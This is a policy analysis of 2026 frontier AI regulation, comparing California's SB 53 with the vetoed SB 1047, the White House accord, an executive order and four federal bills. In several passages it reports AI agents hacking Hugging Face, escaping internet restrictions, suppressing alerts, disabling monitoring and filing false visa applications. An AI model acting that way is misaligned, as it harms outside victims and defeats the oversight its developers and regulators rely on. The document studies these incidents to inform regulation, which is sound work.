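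SB 53 therefore relies on whistleblowers, but few people qualify for its special protection, which covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 1047 would have protected all employees, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrower coverage to late amendments. An engineer who maintains a company's software package service might be the first to notice that agents are using it to reach the internet, but she might not be covered. A general Californian law still protects her if she reports a violation of SB 53, but much of what is dangerous in AI development is legal.

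SB 53 also omits damages, which SB 1047 had provided for in suits by the Attorney General. A company whose computers an AI agent has wrecked must therefore rely on ordinary law for compensation. This omission goes back to the expert report. Stein and Harris (2025) complain in *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability* that the report hardly considered whether victims should be able to make developers pay.

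There is still a reasonable case for starting with disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment. These judgements are compatible if a second law soon follows SB 53.

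### Should the trigger be the model or the company?

SB 53's revenue test is an entity-based trigger. The former Trump administration adviser Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for such triggers in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They proposed that rules for frontier AI apply to the large companies that develop it rather than to individual models.

The Hugging Face attack supports their case, because the agents came from many separate runs and the danger came from the company's shared network and its handling of alerts. A rule that assessed each model separately could have missed that danger. A company-wide duty also covers experimental versions that never become products. A company cannot avoid the duty by training a capable model with less compute, since its revenue stays the same. Revenue is easy to check because large companies already have to calculate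 it for investors and tax authorities.

Revenue measures sales, so a revenue threshold can miss a laboratory that spends billions of dollars of investors' money on a dangerous model before it earns anything. Revenue also lags. SB 53 uses the previous calendar year's figure, so a company that went from no sales to $2 billion during 2026 would not count as large until January 2027. Research spending would be a better sign of what a laboratory can build, and Anthropic's proposed federal rule accepts either measure. But spending is harder for outsiders to see, and a company has some freedom in deciding which costs to call research.

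A revenue test alone would also cover far too many companies. A supermarket chain that trained a small model to predict demand for milk would have to write a plan for preventing biological attacks. SB 53 avoids this by applying the heaviest duties only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue thresholds. But a dangerous developer that falls below either threshold escapes those duties.

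### Four developers under SB 53

A large American laboratory such as OpenAI meets both tests and has all the duties. It must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months, so the state learns something about models that are not on sale. The public learns less, because the developer has to publish its report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others, and sharing it with outside evaluators does not count.

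Under SB 53, a laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no revenue would count as a frontier developer, but not a large one, if it trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It would have to publish nothing unless it released the model, and then little more than a contact address, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, and its intended uses and restrictions. It would have to report critical safety incidents, make no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and leave its safety staff free to speak up. But the Attorney General could not seek the $1 million penalty against it, because that applies only to large frontier developers. SB 1047, the vetoed bill, would have applied in full if the training compute had cost more than $100 million, which makes this the clearest case in which its trigger was better.

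SB 53 does not exempt foreign companies or open-weight models, but DeepSeek-V3 used only about a thirtieth of the compute needed to fall under the law. A larger successor could use enough, and if its developer belonged to a big technology group, the whole group's revenue would count toward the law's revenue threshold. Publishing the weights would then require a full report on the model, though a company with no staff or assets in California might not write one.

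SB 1047 would have required more of open-weight developers because its duty of care, which SB 53 dropped, extended to versions of the model that other people had altered. If someone removed the safeguards and used the model in an attack, the original developer might have had to show that it had taken reasonable care to prevent this. That is hard to show for a model anyone can download, and TIME reports that critics feared the bill would squash the open-source community.

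The last case is a start-up that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and uses another 10^23 to adapt it to legal work. The adapted model is a frontier model under SB 53, because the original training counts towards the model's total. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" computing power above the threshold, and the start-up has used only a thousandth of that amount. The natural reading is that the start-up has no duties, though a lawyer could argue that the original training counts towards its total too. SB 1047 was clearer, because it treated a company that adapted a covered model as a developer only if the adaptation took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

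### What the first year has produced

Almost nobody outside the state government knows how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53. The law exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised totals until January 2027. An undated legal guide, Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, says the office had not yet released its official reporting system and was offering contact details in the meantime. The guide also points out that the law does not define "discover", although the 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery.

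Carnegie's study appeared ten months after SB 53 took effect and still treats some basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents. It calls the law a critical first step but argues for better evaluation, fuller reporting of serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement. One contributor now works for the Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic, while Ball, who advised on the study, has joined OpenAI. Such ties bring unusual expertise, but they are also a reason to want a second opinion from someone with less stake in the approach.

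The attack on Hugging Face was the first serious test of the reporting duty, and SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report it. An incident must be reported if it causes harm on the scale of a catastrophe, or if stolen weights or a loss of control cause death or injury. Nobody died or was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the threshold in roughly these terms, but the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

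That category fits the attack poorly, since investigators found little sign that the agents meant to deceive people. It better fits a later discovery, which OpenAI reported in October, that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI would still have to judge the behaviour deceptive and the added risk material, and it has obvious reasons not to.

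SB 1047 would have set a lower threshold for reporting. Developers would have had 72 hours to report unrequested behaviour by a model, or a critical failure of technical controls, if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI discovered the takeover of an internal service in early July. If that incident had qualified, the deadline for reporting it would have passed before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

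On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack under laws older than SB 53. He sued for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, which under Californian law is a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. Press accounts mention no claim under SB 53, and nobody appears to have paid a penalty under it yet.

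The choice of laws makes sense because Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works, and SB 53 offers only fines for breaches of its transparency rules. SB 1047 would have let him ask for such an order directly. The penalties he now seeks are small. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each case counted as one violation, 80 of them would come to $200,000, though the court could count them quite differently.

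OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on any of the claims. But the 80 cases are evidence about SB 53, which did not require OpenAI to report a case unless it had injured someone or met another of the law's narrow tests. The law was meant to generate evidence for later legislation, but most of the evidence that has changed minds this year came from AISI's tests, METR's investigations and OpenAI's own account of the attack. SB 53 may have contributed to some of what companies published, though so much of its record is confidential that it's hard to tell how much.

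### New York, Illinois and a market for auditors

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois have followed it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, writes that Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

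New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It has the same core as SB 53 but gives developers less time to report a safety incident: 72 hours, the same deadline SB 1047 proposed. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

Illinois's SB 315 fills the most obvious gap in SB 53 by requiring developers to have an independent audit of their compliance every year from 2028. An auditor could find that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, which outsiders now learn only if somebody leaks it. The audit wouldn't help if the promise itself was too weak. The Illinois audits will begin two years later than the ones in SB 1047 would have.

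California has meanwhile worked on the supply of auditors, through two bills that Newsom signed in 2026 (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems and models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, as Jefferson Public Radio notes, and no other Californian law does either. Illinois has ordered audits that start in 2028, and the two states' efforts could complement each other if Illinois accepted auditors from California's register.

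Independence will be harder to achieve than registration. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a new panel, which Newsom convened after the summer's incidents, wants state officials to assign auditors to companies. A developer could then no longer replace a critical auditor with a friendlier one. The panel also wants the state to license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lose their independence or expertise.

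The panel's recommendations, published on 18 November 2026, bring back much of SB 1047. Developers would have to undergo independent testing, show that they can shut their models down, and report more kinds of incident within 48 hours. The law would also protect contractors and former employees who raise concerns. Newsom had vetoed mandatory audits and a shutdown capability two years earlier, when the evidence for them consisted mostly of forecasts. He can fairly say that the facts have changed, though Wiener can fairly reply that if Newsom had signed the bill, those duties would have been in force when the agents got out.

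Two of the proposals go beyond SB 1047. One would let the state order a shutdown in an emergency if a developer refused to act. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required the Attorney General to ask a court. The other would let the state limit the use of AI to design new AI, and would require developers to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating research. Like the withdrawal of a licence, a shutdown order could not recall copies of an open-weight model. It would also depend on state officials learning of the danger in time, which makes the wider reporting duty the more urgent reform. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on both, although a federal law could displace any law California passes.

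## The White House accord and reliance on voluntary commitments

No federal law yet imposes safety duties on frontier developers as California's does. The Trump administration has relied instead on a one-page accord with six companies, an executive order that invites developers to show the government their models, and private requests. The accord depends on companies keeping costly promises that nobody can enforce, and supporters of regulation doubt they will.

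### What the companies promised

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI of any kind. AP later listed Sam Altman among the signers, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) names OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman is more likely to have signed, since Altman gave the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference that day.

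The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the accord's text. Each company promises internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment. The controls are to cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will also assess them. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from everyone involved and make sure problems get fixed.

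On paper, some of the accord's commitments go further than the laws already in force. The accord covers training, which is where OpenAI's trouble with its agents began, and no American state will require an outside audit before Illinois does in 2028. But the promises are vague. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or set testing method. The four layers also include no promise to publish an auditor's findings or to hold back a model that fails.

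A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty under it. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei told reporters the accord was "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the problem as solved. The accord allows for a later law, but only "over time", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

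Other laws might still make some of the promises enforceable. A company that falsely claimed to have passed an audit could face a lawsuit for deceiving its customers or investors. If a large developer copied its promises into the safety framework that California requires, the state's Attorney General could fine it for breaking them, at least until it published a weaker framework.

### The SI Force and its deadlines

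On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, to coordinate federal policy under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

The SI Force met the six companies on 3 December and set deadlines for the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They will also announce by then how they plan to introduce the internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same date.

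Four weeks is enough time to sign a contract with an auditor but not to complete a serious audit. The auditors will also arrive up to a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to check a company against. Amodei says Anthropic has already begun working with evaluators embedded in the company, which gives it a head start.

Clayton has sounded stricter about incidents. After Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted false visa applications, among other things, the SI Force said that notifying victims and repairing the damage was not optional. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* notes that the statement specified no penalties. Clayton wants the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, and the SI Force is considering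 mandatory reporting. He has also argued that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can already deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Those laws may help a company like Hugging Face recover its losses, but they don't require a developer to report a near miss.

### What the executive order requires

The White House issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order places duties on federal agencies, not on developers. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses these tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models".

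Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer can then work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early. In the order, the 30 days come before release to those partners, though Newsday describes them as coming before public release, which may be much later.

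The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It also covers only models with unusual cyber skills, so a model that lacked them but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered. Still, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses how extensive the order's procedures are for a voluntary scheme, including the NSA's tests and a government-managed review period.

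CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the framework was final by 3 August, but the official who confirmed this would not describe its contents. It was still secret in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. There is good reason to keep the cyber tests secret, since they could help attackers. The reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear, and unless it is published, outsiders can't tell whether officials treat competing companies alike.

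### Is approval before release the law?

Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Neither the executive order nor the accord requires such approval. The administration has mostly made requests, though it used a binding order in at least one case.

The requests began before the executive order. In spring 2026 Anthropic wanted to give more companies access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. According to thezvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the White House refused and Anthropic complied, although the legal basis was unclear. Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, reports that the Commerce Department placed an export-control order on Anthropic in June, and that Anthropic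 then withdrew its Mythos and Fable models. Unlike a request, an export-control order has legal force. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* says the government blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced systems.

Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. In a memo to staff that Gold quotes, Altman wrote that officials were approving access "customer by customer", and that this was "not our preferred long term model". Within hours of OpenAI's announcement on 26 June, Anthropic said the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model (AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026)).

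A White House official denied in July that the administration approves private companies' releases, according to a CNBC story in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The denial may be narrowly true, since no law requires a company to wait for approval. But OpenAI had just seen what the Commerce Department could do to a competitor, and had good reason to feel pressure to comply with a request. The current practice is therefore best described as informal pressure, backed by the possibility of export controls. Hashim and colleagues are right about how it works for some models, but a developer can't look up the standard it has to meet or appeal a refusal.

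Informal pressure can work faster than legislation, and it may have given defenders time to repair flaws. It can also interfere with safety testing. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers until it was sure American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). An American statute could protect AISI's access or at least require officials to explain why they cut it off.

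### How far companies have restrained themselves

Pauses that companies chose themselves are better evidence of what they would do alone than releases they limited at the government's request. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent got round internet restrictions during training, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal reported that it then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

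Other companies held back too. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in August, then announced a longer delay to pretraining in November. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. The companies lost money and time through these decisions, which is evidence against the view that AI companies will never slow down voluntarily.

But OpenAI had strong selfish reasons to stop, because its agents had taken over part of its own network and it was facing a Senate inquiry. Its pauses are weaker evidence of what it would do if the danger fell only on other people. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume, and by December AISI had tested a successor to the shelved model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the agents began attacking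 outside systems.

Anthropic's record is mixed in a different way. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it removed that unconditional pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, that exception could apply most of the time. Anthropic still delayed its next model in November, while its rivals were close behind. The delay went beyond what its revised policy seemed to require, but competition had led the company to drop its earlier pledge before anyone needed to rely on it.

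One company's pause did not stop the others either. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's broadest pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, though with restricted access at first. OpenAI unveiled products on 29 September meant to make AI more persistent and independent. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in the same month that it postponed pretraining its successor. So far, companies have paused particular projects for weeks, usually after something went wrong, but they have not shown that they would stop for a year because of a danger that had yet to appear.

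### Why both companies may race

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to slow down for safety or race ahead. The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome is for each company, with A's score first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A scores 3 by slowing down too and 4 by racing, because racing lets it take B's customers. If B races, A scores 0 by slowing down and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had slowed down, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

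A promise does not change the scores, so each company still has a reason to break it. Racing gains a company exactly 1 point in either column, so any penalty worth more than 1 point makes slowing down the better choice. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is unlikely to be enough to deter a company that earns billions.

The model doesn't hold if a company expects to lose more than 1 point on average from accidents caused by racing. That expected loss has the same effect as the penalty, which may explain OpenAI's pauses. The risk of harming outsiders deters a company much less, unless they can sue.

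It can also fail because companies compete over many generations of models. Suppose each slows down as long as the other does, but races forever once the other has raced. If a company values each future round at a fraction *p* of the one before it, its totals are:

always slowing down = 3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + ... = 3 / (1 − *p*)

racing from now on = 4 + *p* + *p*² + ... = 4 + *p* / (1 − *p*)

Slowing down is better if *p* is greater than one third, so even fairly impatient companies could cooperate. But each must be able to see whether the other is racing, and auditors could help only if they shared their findings. The companies must also expect future rounds to matter. If automated research might give the winner a permanent lead, a company may care only about the current round.

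Amodei thinks the scores can change. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", recruits and customers reward the more careful company until others copy it. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them, and says those companies soon become more interested in it. This is plausible for a practice that is easy to adopt, such as publishing test results. It is less plausible for a long delay, and Amodei accepts that commercial pressure also discourages caution.

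Some companies may not want a general slowdown. Zuckerberg has implied that the industry doesn't need one, so Meta might prefer no slowdown to one that applies to everyone. Companies that do want to slow down together face a legal problem. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that the accord's plan for regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI. If a law set the pace for every company, competitors would not need to agree on one.

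### Would binding rules give China the lead?

The administration's main objection is that an American law binds only American companies. In the table, the United States would have to slow down while China remained free to race. Trump put off signing an earlier version of his executive order because it "could have been a blocker" to America's lead, according to The Washington Times (2026). Clayton similarly rejects a pause because other countries would keep developing the technology.

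The strength of this argument depends on the rule. An auditor can work while training continues, reporting a break-in takes hours, and better security for model weights would protect the American lead against theft. A mandatory delay, however, would shorten that lead. If every American company matched Anthropic's six-week delay, it would use up about 12 to 23 percent of a lead of six to 12 months, the range Amodei gives. One such delay seems tolerable, but a delay before every new model might not be.

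Amodei proposes combining slower development with export controls on advanced chips. If China has fewer chips, American companies can spend more time on safety without losing their lead. The plan depends on enforcement, and members of Congress are questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China. Huang says he did not know about it. Chip controls also don't stop Chinese developers from learning from American models.

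The other half of Amodei's answer is coordination with China. In September the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a wider dialogue. The channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, but it does not limit what either country builds. A mutual slowdown would require each country to check the other's large training runs, and neither has agreed to such checks.

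Supporters also reply that the rules would cover only a handful of companies, so most American businesses could keep using and adapting AI as before. That is a good answer to the worry that regulation would smother start-ups, but a weaker one to concerns about China, because those few companies hold the lead.

However, the administration cannot consistently object to every delay on the grounds that it helps China. It kept Anthropic from widening access to Mythos and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, presumably because it thought the added security was worth some lost time. To pass a statute, Congress would have to make the same judgement in public.

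## The federal bills before Congress in late 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI safety, by Hashim and colleagues' count, and a narrower one about shutting down AI systems. Neither chamber had passed any of them. All four would let a federal official stop a dangerous model in at least some circumstances. They differ on whether a developer needs permission before releasing a model, and on how they treat models that the developer never releases.

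Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with two more representatives from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In November Trahan published a summary of a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, also on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that this was two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach.

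The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, first released an outline on 19 November. (Senator Mark Warner has given the same name to a different proposal.) Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. In October he had said that voluntary safeguards face "too much of a collective action problem", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. The prisoner's dilemma between two racing companies is one such problem.

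### The four bills compared

The FRONTIER Act details below come from the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A dash marks a detail that Hashim and colleagues omit from their comparison.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Anyone training a model with over 10^26 operations; more duties above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years; most duties above $5 billion and $10 billion | Developers of advanced models; threshold — | Developers of frontier models; threshold — | Companies whose system cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million the year before |
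| Covered stage | Training, internal use and release | Release; earlier stages — | Internal deployment and release, with possible limits on development | Systems offered to others; incidents in structured testing excluded |
| Evaluator | Private auditors, plus licensed private assessors for the largest developers | Private assessors | Government staff inside the companies | No outside evaluator described |
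| Power to block | Commerce Secretary can suspend a model for 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can block a release or order an emergency halt | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for violating an emergency order | — | Civil penalties and liability to victims; amounts — | Up to $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an emergency order |
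| Start | Main duties after one year; private assessments after about 18 months | — | Emergency orders almost at once; most of the rest after 18 months | Rules due 90 days after enactment |
| State law | July text: displaces state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports. Revision: displaces only weaker rules | Keeps stronger state laws | Keeps stronger state laws | No provision described; Lieu opposes a federal ceiling |

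The FRONTIER Act would cover some developers that California's SB 53 barely regulates. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no revenue would have to report incidents within 72 hours and could face penalties if it didn't. It would still be exempt from the audits, because those apply only to "large" developers, which must meet both a revenue test and a spending test. Requiring only one of the tests, as Anthropic's framework does, would extend the audits to developers that spend enough but lack the revenue.

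The bill also lets officials raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Officials must consider advances in efficiency, but if those advances bring a dangerous model below 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

### Asking permission or waiting for an order

Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, like the one Altman requested in 2023, that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Blumenthal and Hawley, who led the 2023 hearing, had proposed a similar check in 2025. Their bill would have required developers above a compute threshold to submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

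Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model without prior approval. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer could then demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could also appeal to a federal court.

The choice between a licensing system and an emergency power matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose tests cannot settle whether a new model would help a trained biologist make a weapon, as happened with some of Anthropic's models this year. A licensing system would keep the model off the market until the regulator was satisfied, while an emergency power would let it go on sale unless the government could make a case against it.

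The emergency power may be broader than it sounds, however. The House text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass harm. Under a literal reading, the harm need not be close as long as the risk exists now. Any model with dangerous skills and weak safeguards could meet that definition, though a court might read "imminent" more narrowly.

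Assessors under the FRONTIER Act would apply a different standard, asking whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and carries a one in 1,000 chance of causing a million deaths. The expected loss is 1,000 deaths, or $10 billion if each is valued at $10 million, so the model would pass. Many people would refuse that gamble, especially since they would bear the risk while the developer collected much of the benefit. The SAFE draft would instead have the government set safety standards that models must meet, which could rule out such a risk whatever the benefits.

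### Government or private evaluators

The SAFE draft would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies release them or deploy them internally. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills rely on private bodies called independent verification organisations.

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed organisation to judge, at least every six months, whether their precautions were adequate. As the Foundation for American Innovation explains, only the second check assesses how safe a developer's practices are; a developer that promised very little in its framework could pass the first every year.

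To discourage lenient assessments, the bill would require assessors to prove they are independent of the industry, and would revoke their licences if models they have verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards. Assessors would keep their licences if they had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to adopt.

But licensed assessors would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Some immunity may be needed to attract firms, since one mistake could otherwise bankrupt them, but this much would leave a careless assessor with little to lose except its licence.

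The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues for government evaluators in its comments on a different proposal. There are only about five frontier laboratories, so officials might assess them faster and more independently than a private evaluation industry that does not yet exist. Officials can also use classified information about threats. But being independent of the companies would not make them independent of the president.

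### Liability for what a model does

The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under ordinary negligence law, if an AI agent damages a company's computers, the company usually has to prove that the developer was careless. If SAFE's liability did not depend on carelessness, the company would only have to prove that the developer's model caused the damage and how much it cost.

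Liability would give developers a reason to prevent harm to outsiders. Suppose a cyber test has a 5 percent chance of causing $20 million in damage to another company, for an expected loss of $1 million. Better isolation would cost $300,000 and halve the chance, reducing the expected loss by $500,000. A developer would have a financial reason to buy the isolation if it had to pay for all the damage, but not if it paid for none. Officials don't need to know which kind of isolation works best, so liability partly avoids Hayek's objection that regulators lack information.

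Liability works less well for the worst harms. No company could compensate the victims of a pandemic, so the threat of damages cannot deter it in proportion to the danger. It is also unclear whether an "unintended" action would include a cyberattack that a criminal had asked for. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two other proposals that would create grounds for suing the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents: the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act.

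### Limits on the growth of capabilities

SAFE is also the only one of the three main bills that would let the government slow AI development directly, according to Hashim and colleagues. Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, could make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim thinks would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

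A limit on capabilities would be hard to enforce with current measurements. If CAISI allowed Anthropic's models to improve at no more than twice their earlier pace, nobody could tell whether Anthropic was complying, because METR's range of estimates extends well above and below that limit. A limit on inputs, such as the computing power a company devotes to automated research, would be easier to check, but the company could still speed up by finding better methods.

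Most of the SAFE draft would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in June 2027, the main duties would start in December 2028. Jack Clark thinks it more likely than not that an AI will have built its own successor by then. The emergency orders would cover some of the gap, but the evaluators who might warn the Commerce Secretary would not yet have to be in place.

The FRONTIER Act's most demanding check could take just as long. Officials would have 180 days to write rules for licensing assessors, and the largest developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an assessor. Even if officials met their deadline and issued a licence the same day, developers would have about 18 months. Lieu's bill gives the Department of Homeland Security only 90 days to write its rules, but that deadline is easier to meet because the main requirement is being able to turn a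 system off.

### The Hugging Face model under each bill

Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act just after the Hugging Face breach, but the bill might not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model that did most of the hacking. The model may well have met the bill's first test, a training cost above $100 million at US cloud prices. At an illustrative $2 per chip per hour, $100 million would pay for about 7 × 10^25 operations, and OpenAI has described the model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

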